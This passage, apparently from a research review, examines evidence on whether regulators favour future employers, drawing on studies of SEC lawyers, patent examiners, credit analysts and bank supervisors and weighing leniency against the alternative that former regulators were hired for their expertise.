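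The other was facing a defence firm that employed many former SEC lawyers. These firms' clients paid lower damages, though they were just as likely to face criminal proceedings or to see their chief executive charged. SEC lawyers may have been lenient with old friends or possible employers. But former SEC lawyers may also be unusually good at defending people against the SEC, which would lower damages without any leniency.

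Cases that ended in a lawyer's last year at the agency were less likely to include a charge against the chief executive. The researchers note that both main hypotheses could predict this, since a lawyer who already has a job lined up has little reason to keep impressing employers. They also ran a much better test, comparing each lawyer's earlier and final cases, but only 15 lawyers had both. The share of these lawyers' cases with a charge against the chief executive fell from 75% to 58%, while the share with criminal proceedings rose from 39% to 62%. With so few lawyers, neither change was statistically significant.

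Younger lawyers, who have more of their careers ahead of them, were no different from older ones. Lawyers who later joined specialist firms were, if anything, tougher on local companies, whose law firms were the most likely to hire them.

These comparisons cover five situations and three outcomes, giving 15 main tests. Four were significant at the 10% level or better, and three of those pointed towards leniency. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results. The signs of rent-seeking are therefore worth following up, but none is strong on its own.

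The study also covers people who arrive from industry. The researchers knew where the lawyer had worked before in 195 lawyer-cases, and 141 of these involved someone hired from a law firm. Outcomes in those 141 did not differ from outcomes in cases involving other recruits.

### Objections to the study

The journal published a response alongside the study, *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"* (Hayes, 2015). Hayes questioned how the researchers measured revolving-door incentives and regulatory oversight, and judged the study too limited to support meaningful conclusions. That seems too severe, since the study is evidence against the idea that departing trial lawyers routinely litigate less aggressively. But both measures have real problems.

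The study infers a lawyer's incentives from what the lawyer did later, so someone who spent years hoping for a law-firm job and never got one counts as a career official. If every lawyer at the SEC went a little easier on defendants because any of them might want to leave one day, the study would find no difference between those who left and those who stayed. Grading the future employers by specialisation and comparing younger and older lawyers both help, but they still compare people inside the same agency. A change in the rules on later employment would be a better test.

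Toughness is hard to measure because 93% of the cases settled, and a settlement can mean that the SEC all but dropped its charges or that the defendant accepted the full penalty. One academic told GAO that an official might settle on generous terms to gain a good name in the industry while still closing the case successfully. DeHaan and colleagues ignored whether a case settled and looked at what the SEC obtained. This is sensible, but low damages may still reflect a soft lawyer, a bankrupt company, or a decision to spare shareholders who were themselves the victims. The researchers therefore analysed separately whether there were any damages and how large they were. They also used criminal proceedings and charges against chief executives, which don't depend on the company's ability to pay.

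The study's most serious gap is that it omits cases the SEC never brought. While the SEC's Fort Worth office was declining to investigate Stanford, there was no court case, so a study of court cases would have missed those decisions. Most of the lawyers in the sample probably belonged to the SEC's trial unit, which takes over once the agency has decided to bring charges, but favours are easiest to hide when investigators do them before that point.

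The researchers had no data on dropped inquiries, so they tried an indirect test. They reasoned that when a scandal gets heavy press coverage, the SEC has little choice but to act, and a lawyer who wanted to help the company could only seek a milder outcome. They found no sign of milder outcomes in the most heavily covered quarter of cases. This is mildly reassuring about how lawyers handle famous scandals, but leniency would be most conspicuous in those cases, so the result is little evidence of how they handle complaints that get no press coverage.

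Much of the SEC's other work never reaches a court either. Its staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years, and companies can negotiate over the changes that staff request (*The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The lawyer study also leaves out rule-making and cases heard by the SEC's own administrative judges. Michael Smallberg of POGO did not dispute the findings, but told The New York Times that he doubted "a single study could possibly track all the ways" the revolving door might matter (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*). The researchers acknowledge that an average can also hide individual favours.

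### Law firms as employers

Most of the departing lawyers joined firms that defend accused companies, and a defence firm's interests differ from those of its clients. Aggressive enforcement creates work for defence lawyers, so these firms may want to hire lawyers with a tough record. In the earlier restaurant example, the equivalent is an inspector who hopes to join a consultancy that helps kitchens pass inspections. A restaurant chain might reward the inspector for ignoring its mouse droppings, but the consultancy would gain little from that and might get more business if inspectors were strict.

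The researchers checked for more direct favours. None of the lawyers in the sample joined a law firm they had litigated against. Four joined a firm that at some point defended a case with one of those opponents, but in three of these instances the two firms worked together after the lawyer had left the SEC. Such favours were evidently rare in these cases. This doesn't show that officials are equally strict when the company they are judging could hire them itself, as companies can with patent examiners and credit analysts.

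SEC lawyers rarely move to or from firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, according to Platt (2021). This complicates the human capital hypothesis. Skill at proving fraud should be at least as useful to a firm that sues companies as to one that defends them, so if employers were hiring only for that skill, one would expect SEC lawyers to move to and from both kinds of firm. Defence firms may instead be paying for knowledge of how SEC staff think, or for contacts there. Pay and professional culture could also explain the imbalance.

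Whatever the reason, it affects lawyers' incentives. A lawyer whose outside prospects lie almost entirely with the defence bar has more reason to be someone its members respect and can work with than a lawyer with offers from both sides, who could risk making enemies on one of them. A lawyer who depends on the defence bar for future work could still win large penalties, but might be less willing to pursue legal theories that the whole defence bar regards as unreasonable. The study of 336 lawyers could not detect this, because the effect would apply to those who stayed as well as to those who left.

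### The people who set the agenda

A trial lawyer may have little opportunity to be lenient. SEC officials told GAO that numerous staff and supervisors take part in decisions to litigate or settle, and that other divisions, the general counsel's office and the commissioners then review those decisions. DeHaan and colleagues answer that if trial lawyers have no influence over outcomes, there is no reason to worry about where they work next. That is a fair point about trial lawyers, but it doesn't settle whether their superiors have more freedom.

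Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, argue that concern about the revolving door should focus on the directors who run the SEC's five main operations. They find that the agency's daily work is highly collaborative and that several levels of review make rent-seeking by ordinary staff much less likely. Directors, however, can individually shape the agency's priorities and how it talks about them.

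A director can reduce enforcement against a type of misconduct without interfering in any particular case, by deciding that the SEC should spend less time on it. The staff will then bring fewer cases of that type, though they may pursue each one as aggressively as before. Statistics on court outcomes would not show this change, or whether the director's motive was a future job, a sincere view about priorities or a shortage of staff.

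Barasch ran enforcement in one regional office and did not hold this rank, but he had some of the same power. In March 2005 an SEC lawyer presented months of work on Stanford to a meeting of regulators. She told the SEC Office of Inspector General that Barasch and the head of the Fort Worth office took her aside immediately afterwards and said they were not interested. The case had not reached the layers of review that GAO described, which apply to cases that staff want to bring or settle.

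## Patent examiners and credit analysts: decisions about a future employer

None of the departing lawyers in the SEC study joined a law firm they had litigated against, so the study could not show how officials treat a future employer. Patent records can show this, because examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office regularly judge applications from law firms that later hire them.

An inventor who wants a patent usually pays a law firm to write the application and argue for it. The main part of the application is a list of claims, which define what nobody else may make or use without permission. A claim to "a chair" would be broad, and a claim to "a folding chair with a steel frame" would be narrower. The examiner can accept a claim or reject it with reasons, and the firm can then narrow it and try again. Almost any application can end in a patent if the firm narrows its claims far enough,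 so when one fails, it is usually because the firm decided that the claims the examiner would accept weren't worth having. With a lenient examiner, more applications succeed and the successful ones keep broader claims.

Examiners have a lot of freedom. A supervisor must review their decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, call this review mostly a "rubber stamp", because supervisors have their own cases and an incentive to keep their unit's output high. Examiners and law firms also know who they are dealing with. Each official letter has a cover sheet that names the examiner and the law firm but has no space for the company behind the invention. The sheet for Google's 1998 application to patent its PageRank search algorithm names the law firm Harrity & Snyder, but not Google.

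After two years, an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000 at 2024 rates. A former examiner without a law degree can expect $100,000 or more at a law firm, and one with a law degree can start at up to $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann consider this gap fairly narrow and suspect the temptation is greater in many other regulated industries.

### Comparing one examiner across firms

Raw grant rates are a poor measure of favours, because firms differ in their clients and drafting, and examiners differ in strictness. Finnegan Henderson hired 48 examiners, more than any other law firm, and got patents for 54% of its applications. Harrity & Harrity hired 11 and got patents for 88%.

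A better method is to compare how one examiner treats a future employer with how the same examiner treats other firms, and then check how other examiners treat that employer. Suppose an examiner called Ana later joins Firm X. These grant rates are invented:

| | Applications from Firm X | Applications from other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 70% |
| Other examiners | 68% | 65% |

Ana's grant rate is 10 percentage points higher for Firm X than for other firms. Some of that gap may be because Firm X files better applications, since the other examiners' grant rate is also 3 points higher for Firm X. Subtracting those 3 points leaves 7. Ana's general generosity can't explain the remaining gap, because it applies equally to all firms. The general quality of Firm X's work can't explain it either, because the other examiners see that too.

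Tabakovic and Wollmann use a regression to make this comparison for all examiners and firms at once. In simplified form:

chance of a grant = examiner's baseline + firm's baseline + year effect + β × (1 if the firm later hires the examiner, 0 if not)

β corresponds to Ana's 7 points. The baselines, which economists call fixed effects, absorb anything about an examiner or a firm that stays the same throughout.

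The way the office assigns work also helps. Each application goes to a unit that handles one narrow technology, and the unit gives it to an examiner more or less at random, so Ana can't pick out Firm X's easiest cases. But the method needs many recorded decisions by named officials, which would be hard to get for people who test AI models.

### What a million decisions show

The July 2024 revision of the study covers 1,023,669 decisions on applications filed from late 2001 to 2015. Tabakovic and Wollmann traced where examiners went using the patent office's public list of people licensed to file patents for others, which gives each person's workplace. Examiners who later joined that profession handled 7% of the applications.

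They granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, however strict the comparison:

| What the comparison holds constant | Extra grants to a later employer |
|---|---|
| Year, type of technology, examiner's experience | 11.9 percentage points |
| The same, plus the firm's baseline | 11.4 |
| Year and the examiner's baseline | 9.1 |
| Year and both baselines | 8.5 |

The last row is equivalent to Ana's 7 points. Its margin of error is wide, from about 3 to 14 points, but excludes zero.

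Tabakovic and Wollmann also express the range as 12.6% to 17.6% more patents. Those percentages imply a base grant rate of about 67%, compared with 63% across all applications, probably because they use the average for examiners who left, who were about 4.5 points more generous to everyone. A future employer that files 100 applications can therefore expect about 76 to 79 patents instead of 67. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to treat the general 4.5 points as a sign of capture, since generous people may be more likely to leave.

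These headline figures have barely changed between versions. An early draft, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2017), in *Effects of Regulatory Capture*, put the effect at 9 to 11 points. According to the two economists' research brief for the Cato Institute, the May 2018 version had the same range as the revision, 8.5 to 11.9 points. The main change is in how they describe recessions.

The study takes its career data from snapshots of the public list, the earliest from January 2009, so someone who left the patent office in 2004 and changed firms in 2007 would appear under the wrong employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that few practitioners change firms, and such errors would normally make the effect look smaller than it is.

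### Firms that might have hired them

An examiner who wants to leave for a job at a firm doesn't know which firms will have vacancies, and so has reason to be lenient with several. Tabakovic and Wollmann could not observe which firms an examiner had in mind, but surveys suggest that location matters most to job seekers once they have chosen a type of work. They therefore looked at applications from other firms near the one that eventually hired the examiner, and left out the employer's own.

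After adjusting for each examiner's and city's baseline grant rate, examiners' grant rates were 5.0 percentage points higher for firms in the same ZIP code as their later employer, and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city. The ZIP code difference is more than half the 8.5 points for the later employers themselves. The city estimate is less stable, and falls to a statistically insignificant 1.0 points without the city baselines.

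This result also helps address selection. If law firms hired examiners who had already approved their applications, that could explain the extra patents for the hiring firm, but not those for a nearby firm that didn't hire the examiner.

However, nearby firms may share ties to the same examiner as well as a location. Almost half of the examiners who became practitioners stayed in the Washington area, close to the patent office, where they may have known people at several firms. The baseline for a city accounts for any advantage that its firms have with all examiners, but not for an individual examiner's ties to people there.

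Tabakovic and Wollmann tried to address this problem by using a preference that examiners had formed before they joined the patent office. Examiners who left tended to join firms near their old college, and they had also granted more patents to firms near it. Examiners who stayed did not favor firms near their college in this way, which counts against simple loyalty to a home region as the explanation.

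The college test is a clever idea, but its published table has problems. The table gives distances in miles and a coefficient of −0.0084, which would mean that moving a firm 120 miles farther away cuts its chance of a patent from 100% to zero, so the true unit must be larger. If the unit is a thousand miles, each extra thousand miles lowers the chance of a grant by less than one percentage point. The table also reports 952,162 observations for a sample supposedly limited to examiners who left, but those examiners handled only about 72,000 applications in the main data. These may be labelling mistakes, but they make the test hard to rely on.

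### Years with few jobs

Law firms hired about three times as many examiners in a strong year such as 2005 as in a weak one such as 2009.

The favours followed the same cycle, as the rent-seeking hypothesis predicts. Examiners favoured their later employers by an average of 7.4 points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. The pattern was even clearer for firms near the later employer. These yearly estimates don't use a baseline for each examiner, so they are comparable to the 11.4 in the table above, not the 8.5.

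Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) wrote in *Revolving Doors and Regulatory Capture*, a column from the time of the original study, that the leniency "disappears" in a bust. The 2024 revision describes the effect only as weaker in recessions. The milder wording is easier to defend, because 7.4 points is not zero and there are at most 16 estimates, one per year.

Even so, the link to the job market is the study's most direct evidence on motive.

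### Broader claims and fewer citations

Examiners can also be lenient about what a patent covers. Strict examination narrows a claim by adding qualifying words, for example by changing "a folding chair" to "a folding chair with a steel frame." In about 457,000 successful applications, examination lengthened the shortest independent claim (one that doesn't refer to another claim) by an average of 65 words. When the firm later hired the examiner, the increase was smaller by 11.5 to 13.9 words, roughly a fifth.

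The firms also lost fewer claims during examination, but this result is less reliable. The revision states that examination removes an average of 2.1 independent claims, but the average in Tabakovic and Wollmann's appendix is 0.33. The 2.1 appears to be the standard deviation, a measure of spread, which the appendix lists as 2.07. The benefit to later employers also shrinks from 1.4 claims to 0.4 when extreme values are limited, and Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that the claims data contain errors they could not correct.

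They judged the patents' quality by counting citations. New patents cite the earlier ones they build on, so an important invention tends to collect many citations. If examiners are more lenient with a future employer, they should approve more of its weak inventions, and the patents they grant it should have fewer citations on average.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patents received 21% to 27% fewer citations when the examiner who granted them later worked for the firm that received them. Those figures are approximations from logarithmic regressions, and the exact conversion is 19% to 24%. The models behind them don't include a baseline for each examiner, but a simpler model with that baseline also shows a significant drop. Patents granted to firms in the same ZIP code as the later employer received 6% to 8% fewer citations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in the main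 models.

Citations are an imperfect measure because they reflect an invention's influence more than whether the examiner should have approved it. A valid patent on a minor improvement may never be cited. Tabakovic and Wollmann considered using court rulings and the decisions of the European and Japanese patent offices instead, but found too few usable cases.

Patents granted by the examiners who left received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann cautiously suggest that these examiners may have made better decisions overall, except about firms where they might want to work.

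### Other explanations for the patent results

Technical expertise probably doesn't explain the effect. An examiner who understands batteries might approve battery patents readily and then join a firm that files a lot of them, but the patent office's units are narrow enough to make this an unlikely explanation. For example, one unit handles the mechanical parts of disk drives, while others handle their signal processing. The effect is also about the same size, at 7.6 to 11.3 points, when the comparison includes only firms that hired at least one examiner, which tend to be large patent specialists. And an expert good at recognising valuable inventions should have granted patents with more citations, not fewer. An examiner could still have a speciality within a unit, but that wouldn't explain why the effect grows when firms are hiring.

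Another possibility is that the hiring firms filed better applications. The firm's baseline accounts for firms whose applications are generally better. But an examiner might happen to receive several excellent applications from one firm, approve them, and apply for a job there because the work was impressive. Tabakovic and Wollmann reply that examiners already know these established firms' reputations, so a few good applications shouldn't change their opinions much. The low citation counts are a stronger objection to this explanation, since excellent applications should not produce weak patents.

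An application counts as a failure when the firm gives up, so a firm on good terms with an examiner might also win more patents by persisting for longer, even if the examiner shows it no leniency. But extra rounds of argument should add words to the claims, and the claims of firms that later hired the examiner gained fewer words than usual.

A version that is harder to dismiss is that some firms learn what a particular examiner will accept, and could then get mediocre inventions approved with few changes. That would fit the evidence on grants, claims and citations, but it would not explain why the effect is larger in years when the job market is good, or why it extends to neighbouring firms.

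Finally, an examiner might just like the firm. In the 2017 draft, Tabakovic and Wollmann illustrate this with a defence official who thinks Boeing has the best technology, and so buys from it and later works there. Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018) points out that the employers here are law firms, so the results don't come from examiners who all want to work for Google. Few people are likely to prefer one patent law firm to another that strongly.

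Examiners may still feel strongly about the people they deal with. They talk to patent lawyers by phone and in person, and the office doesn't require them to record these conversations. The claims and citations don't show whether an examiner acted from friendship or ambition, because an examiner would approve a friend's weak application as easily as a future employer's. The results for neighbouring firms and for good hiring years count against friendship as the explanation. A firm with vacancies might be friendlier to examiners, which would make their liking for it rise and fall with the job market too, but this explanation differs little from the rent-seeking hypothesis.

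No single test rules out every alternative explanation, but an alternative would have to account for all of the results, and favours for likely employers are a simpler explanation. The study does not show that anyone made a deal.

*Caught in the Revolving Door* found a similar pattern in the timing at the US Department of Agriculture, where it examined officials who left to become lobbyists. Firms got faster approval for new biotech crops only in the period immediately before an official moved to an in-house lobbying job. They gained no advantage once the former official was lobbying for them. This is evidence of better treatment but not of lower safety standards, because a fast approval isn't necessarily a careless one.

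### Credit analysts who favoured future employers

Credit rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors and financial rules rely on their ratings, so their analysts do a similar job to regulators without being public officials. Many of these analysts later work for the businesses they rate or for the banks that sell the rated products.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who moved to companies whose credit they had rated. Several agencies often rate the same company, so a rating from an agency whose analyst isn't leaving can serve as a benchmark. Suppose two agencies have always given a manufacturer the same grade, but one agency's grade rises above the other's shortly before one of its analysts leaves to join the manufacturer. A real improvement in the manufacturer's finances should have raised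 both grades.

The analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before they moved, with no sign that they did so for other companies. The inflated ratings also became less informative when measured against the market's view of the company's credit. This suggests that the analysts' optimism was misplaced, rather than based on good private reasons.

The inflation was small. Tabakovic and Wollmann report an effect of 0.18 to 0.23 of a notch (one step on the rating scale), which is equivalent to about one rating in five being a notch too high.

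### Credit analysts who were more accurate

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, asked more broadly whether the analysts who left for investment banks were better or worse at their jobs. The data cover 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 ratings from 2000 to 2009. The ratings were for securitised products, which bundle loans such as mortgages and give investors a share of the repayments. About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank, and 13% joined one whose products they had personally rated.

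Accuracy is easier to measure here than in most public agencies. A separate team at Moody's monitors each rating after the original analyst has finished, and changes it if the risk looks different. Kempf's 2017 draft measures an analyst's inaccuracy as the average gap, in notches, between the original rating and the one three years later. It compares analysts who rated the same type of product in the same half-year, so an analyst who specialised in mortgages doesn't look worse than one who rated car loans just because the housing market crashed.

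The banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than comparable colleagues was 5.5 percentage points more likely to join a prestigious bank by the end of the next half-year, a 78% increase over the average chance of 7%. Kempf also found the link when measuring accuracy by investors' actual losses, which Moody's monitoring team could not influence.

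This could simply mean that banks are good at finding talented people. To see whether the prospect of a bank job also made analysts work harder, Kempf compared each analyst's accuracy when such a job was more or less likely. One test used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff, and the other used departures by colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated different products, since their moves might signal or create openings. Across the two tests, accuracy improved by an estimated 38% to 44% when the chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation.

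In the first draft of the demand test, Kempf identified 18 occasions when a major bank announced its first product of a certain type, such as one built from student loans. Only analysts who rated that type of product could then expect more job openings. Their ratings became about one notch more accurate relative to other analysts' ratings. The improvement came from the analysts whose backgrounds made them most likely to move into banking, which is hard to explain if the products had simply become easier to rate.

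These results strongly support the human capital hypothesis. They also show how the same person behaves as job prospects change, which is evidence the SEC study lacked. The test using colleagues' departures is less secure because it assumes that a departure affects the remaining analysts only through their own job prospects, when it might also change their workload or morale.

### Why the two studies differ

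The findings are compatible because the studies are mostly about different decisions. Cornaggia and colleagues studied ratings of the company that later hired the analyst. Kempf's main result covers all of an analyst's ratings, few of which were for a future employer's products. Of the 66 analysts in the 2017 draft who joined a prestigious bank, only 14 had rated that bank's products in their last year at Moody's, so any favours would barely affect the average.

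Kempf found signs of favours when looking at future employers separately. Optimistic ratings did not improve an analyst's chances of a bank job in general, but optimism about a particular bank's product did make a job at that bank more likely. An earlier draft, *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2016), also found that the analysts who left were more accurate than their colleagues, except on products from their future employers. The patent examiners showed a similar pattern. The patents they granted received more citations overall, but fewer when they granted the patent to a later employer.

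Kempf suggests that much of the disagreement in research on the revolving door comes from differences in what the studies measure. Studies of how people treat a future employer tend to find favours, while studies of their overall record, such as the one on SEC lawyers, tend to find that those who leave are tougher or more skilled.

Kempf concludes that accuracy mattered more than optimism to the analysts' careers. Even at banks whose products an analyst had just rated, optimism influenced hiring only about a quarter as much as accuracy did. Analysts were also almost four times as likely to join a bank whose products they had not recently rated as one whose products they had.

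That last ratio doesn't show that banks avoid hiring the analysts who rate them, or that favours don't help an analyst get hired. An analyst who had recently rated products from 4 of 20 banks and then joined one of the 20 at random would be four times as likely to join a bank they had not rated as one they had.

The incentive also depends on the number of possible employers. An analyst who might work for any of 20 banks gains more from a reputation for accuracy than from pleasing one of them. If only two or three banks were realistic employers, pleasing them would be worth more.

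Market pressure might also make rating analysts more careful than officials. In the 2017 draft, Tabakovic and Wollmann argue that an agency whose ratings become uninformative must improve or go out of business, whereas the patent office keeps its monopoly however well it performs. The argument has some force, but the companies that sell securitised products pay for the ratings, so an agency can lose business by being strict. Moody's and its rivals gave high ratings to many products that later failed, and still survived the financial crisis.

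## Career records in banking and drug regulation: who leaves, and when

Patent decisions and most credit ratings are public, but the grades that American supervisors give banks are confidential, so few outsiders can check whether an examiner went easy on a bank and then took a job there. Career histories are easier to get because many current and former supervisors post them online.

For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected 35,604 profiles from a large professional networking website. About 60% belonged to people who had worked for the Federal Reserve. The rest belonged to people who had worked for state banking departments or for one of three federal agencies, the largest of which was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Some people appeared twice because they had worked for more than one regulator. Removing the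 duplicates left 34,064 people.

The researchers put each person into one of four categories for every year: working for a regulator, working in the private sector, studying, or unemployed. If someone listed both the FDIC and a bank for 2004, the researchers checked the years on either side. They recorded a move out of regulation in 2004 if the person was at the FDIC in 2003 and at the bank in 2005. They treated a gap of one or two years as unemployment and a longer gap as missing information. In the data, someone who spent a few months out of work between two jobs appears to have moved directly from one to the other.

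These rules show when people moved but little about where they went. The search was also by employer, not occupation, so an IT manager who left the Federal Reserve for a software company would count the same as an examiner who joined a bank.

The sample is not representative of everyone who worked at these agencies. The Federal Reserve had roughly 22,000 full-time employees throughout the period, so 21,396 profiles covering some 25 years must leave out many of its former staff. Retired people rarely post a CV. People who do post one may be more interested in changing jobs than colleagues who don't, which would make revolving-door moves look more common than they are.

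### Departures and the business cycle

Outside recessions, about 3.5% of the people in the sample moved from a regulator to the private sector each year in the 1990s, and about 3% did in the years before the financial crisis. These are shares of everyone in the sample who was working, including people who had already left regulation or had not yet joined it, so the share of serving regulators who left each year was higher.

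Fewer people left when jobs were scarce. Between 1988 and 2006, the yearly rate of departures fell by about 1.35 percentage points around a recession, which is more than half its average. Moves into the agencies rose by only about 0.15 points, so in a downturn the agencies gained staff mainly because their own people stayed. The pattern changed after 2007, when the agencies hired heavily to handle the financial crisis and the new rules that followed. Fewer people also left in states where banks were making less money or failing.

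In a blog review of the study, the economist Cochrane (2014) found it striking that about 10% of the sample moved between regulators and industry each year, in either direction, and that this flow had doubled since the crisis. Lucca and colleagues put the total at about 9% and call it low, because about 20% of comparable people who had never worked for a regulator changed jobs each year. The comparison is uneven because the 20% includes every job change, while the 9% includes only moves between a regulator and the private sector and so misses, for example, a former examiner's move from one bank to another.

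Patent examiners favoured their later employers more when firms were hiring. The banking study covers the same swings in the job market but has no data on regulators' decisions to compare with them. Cochrane noted that much of the study is about business cycles and that it doesn't really address the political economy.

### Shorter stays

About 88% of people who joined a banking regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined in 2008. Both figures come from a straight line the researchers fitted to all the starting years from 1988 to 2010. The line falls by 1.2 percentage points a year.

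Adjusting for education and seniority reduces the decline to 0.9 points a year, or 18 points over two decades instead of 24. For stays of more than five years, the adjustment halves the decline, from 16 points to 8. Some of the difference may come from a change in who is in the sample, since the researchers could not assign a seniority level to interns, contractors and people with unusual job titles.

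Some of the decline could also come from relying on online CVs. Someone who spent a year at the FDIC in 1988 might well leave it off a CV in 2013, but someone who spent 2008 there would probably still list it. The people who joined in the 1980s would then seem to have stayed longer, on average, than they did.

People with a master's degree, doctorate or law degree left about two years sooner than other staff, a large gap given the median stay of six years. Lucca and colleagues see a retention problem and warn that tighter limits on later jobs could make it harder to recruit and keep able people unless the agencies also change other incentives.

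Regulators have sometimes seen benefits in short stays. According to a paper summarized on Legal History Blog (2023), American bank supervision agencies in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries recruited competent examiners at low pay on the promise of a later career in banking. The country then had many small banks and few trained bankers. Agency leaders complained about losing experienced staff, but they also thought the banking system gained from it.

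### The enforcement test

The study's only test of motive compares departures with the level of enforcement. Lucca and colleagues counted the severe orders that each federal agency issued in each state and year. These included cease-and-desist orders, which can force a bank to stop growing or sell assets, and decisions to end a bank's deposit insurance. The count excluded penalties against individuals and agreements that a court could not enforce.

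One hypothesis is that banks reward leniency with jobs, in which case fewer regulators should leave for the private sector when enforcement is heavy. The schooling hypothesis predicts more movement both ways then, because people join to learn the rules and later leave to sell what they know.

Moves into and out of regulation were both more common when enforcement was higher. One version of the test compares different states and agencies within the same year, so a national recession can't explain the result. An increase of one standard deviation in enforcement, or about seven more orders, was associated with a rise of about 1.5 percentage points in the rate of moves into regulation, from an average of 5.5%, and about 0.24 points in the rate of moves out, from an average of 3.5%. The researchers concluded that the pattern was inconsistent with quid pro quo and broadly consistent with schooling.

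The test is too indirect to support much confidence in that conclusion. Suppose an agency issues 40 severe orders in one state, and an examiner talks colleagues out of a forty-first, then joins the bank that would have received it. The data would show a departure during a period of heavy enforcement, which counts as evidence against quid pro quo. Without records of individual decisions, researchers can't distinguish this examiner from one who was strict with every bank.

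The number of orders is also a poor measure of strictness, because it depends on how many banks are in trouble, and the enforcement test does not adjust for the health of each state's banks. A lenient agency in a state with many failing banks could issue more orders than a harsh one in a prosperous state.

Heavy enforcement may make former regulators more valuable, because a bank under a cease-and-desist order has to satisfy the agency that issued it and has reason to hire someone who knows how. Local trouble alone probably doesn't explain the extra departures, since in the same study fewer people left when local banks were doing badly. But a surge in demand for former regulators could, even if no regulator had been lenient or had joined the agency to learn the rules.

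The arrivals are even weaker evidence that people join agencies to learn regulation. Agencies hire more people when banks are in trouble, and laid-off bankers need work, so arrivals could rise even if nobody joined for that reason.

The researchers acknowledge most of this. They call the evidence "admittedly naïve" and note that they measured enforcement, whereas the schooling hypothesis is about complicated rules. *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), their summary for the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, cautions against treating the findings as conclusive.

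### State and federal examiners at the same bank

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), an earlier study by the same three economists and Sumit Agarwal, did use confidential grades. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a schedule set in advance. Each inspection ends in a grade from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure), so the researchers could compare how federal and state examiners graded the same bank.

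Federal examiners were much tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of the downgrades, and state examiners were more likely to reverse them with an upgrade. The gap between the two was wider in states where more banks failed, which suggests that the state examiners' leniency was harmful.

To test whether future jobs explained the state examiners' leniency, the researchers used online CVs to estimate what share of each state's examiners later moved into finance. If examiners were giving good grades to win those jobs, the states that sent the most people into finance should have been the most lenient. Lucca and colleagues describe the result as the opposite, with more examiners moving to the private sector where state grades were harsher. The published abstract reports no support for revolving doors as the explanation. Concern for the local economy fits better, because state examiners became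 more lenient, relative to federal ones, as local unemployment rose.

This is better evidence than the enforcement test because it compares grades for the same banks. But it compares whole states, so a few examiners who favoured their future employers would barely change a state's average. The researchers also treat a later job in finance as a sign of an examiner's quality, and a state with able examiners could have both harsher grades and more departures.

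### Grades from individual examiners

No study published by early December 2026 appears to link individual bank examiners' grades to the employers they later joined. Two recent studies come close because they identify who gave each grade.

*Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) studied 13,020 bank inspections led by 2,272 examiners between 1998 and early 2020. A bank's condition should not depend on whose turn it is to inspect it, so any consistent difference between the ratings given by examiners in the same state and period reflects the examiners. At each inspection, a healthy bank that should be rated 2 has an estimated 4.2% chance of receiving an unsatisfactory rating of 3 or worse because of who led the inspection.

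Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, studied 25,245 inspections of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 2005 to 2023. They predicted each inspection grade from earlier grades, financial data and market data, then measured how far the examiner's grade differed from the prediction. Some examiners were persistently tougher than others. A grade one step tougher than predicted led a company to shrink its assets by 5.9%. Unexpectedly lenient grades were followed by more bad loans.

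These results show that examiners have enough discretion to do favours, but they don't show that any examiner does so. Beyhaghi and colleagues attribute the differences between actual and predicted grades to private information, personal judgement and the financial cycle. Tomy (2026), who discussed the work at a conference in February, added that the differences also reflect random noise and anything the prediction model omits. An examiner who gives a future employer a surprisingly good grade might be doing it a favour, or might know something good about the bank that the financial data don't show.

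A researcher with access to the confidential data could separate these explanations by matching examiners to their later employers, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did with patent examiners, and comparing their grades with those other examiners gave the same bank. If the bank's loans then performed worse than its grade implied, good private information would be an unlikely explanation. The researcher could also look separately at the grade for a bank's management, because an examiner can be generous there without misstating any figures. That grade is a subjective judgement that makes up about half of the overall grade, according to Agarwal, Morais and colleagues.

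Such a study would have to pool many examiners, because the lead examiners in the 2024 data averaged only about six inspections each. It would also have to account for the federal law that makes some senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised.

### Banks that hire former regulators

Former regulators are common in senior positions at American financial companies. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, by Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster, found at least one on the board or in upper management at 31% of 994 listed financial firms.

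*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) covers firms' hires of former regulators from 2001 to 2015. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry, or 0.8% if the person was joining the board or the top three executives. Other changes among the top three executives brought no such rise on average. Former regulators also earned more than comparable executives, according to the study's abstract.

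A higher share price doesn't show whether investors expected the new executive to manage risk well or to win gentler treatment from former colleagues at the regulator.

The changes at firms after these hires favour the expertise explanation. In the quarter after the hire, the firm's volatility, excluding movements of the wider market, fell by about 7.5% of its average level. A share that typically moved by 2% a day for firm-specific reasons would now move by about 1.85%. Firms also reduced their leverage (their reliance on borrowed money), partly by paying smaller dividends. Most of these changes were larger when the recruit came from an agency that mainly monitors banks' safety, such as the FDIC, than when the recruit came from one that polices markets, such as the SEC.

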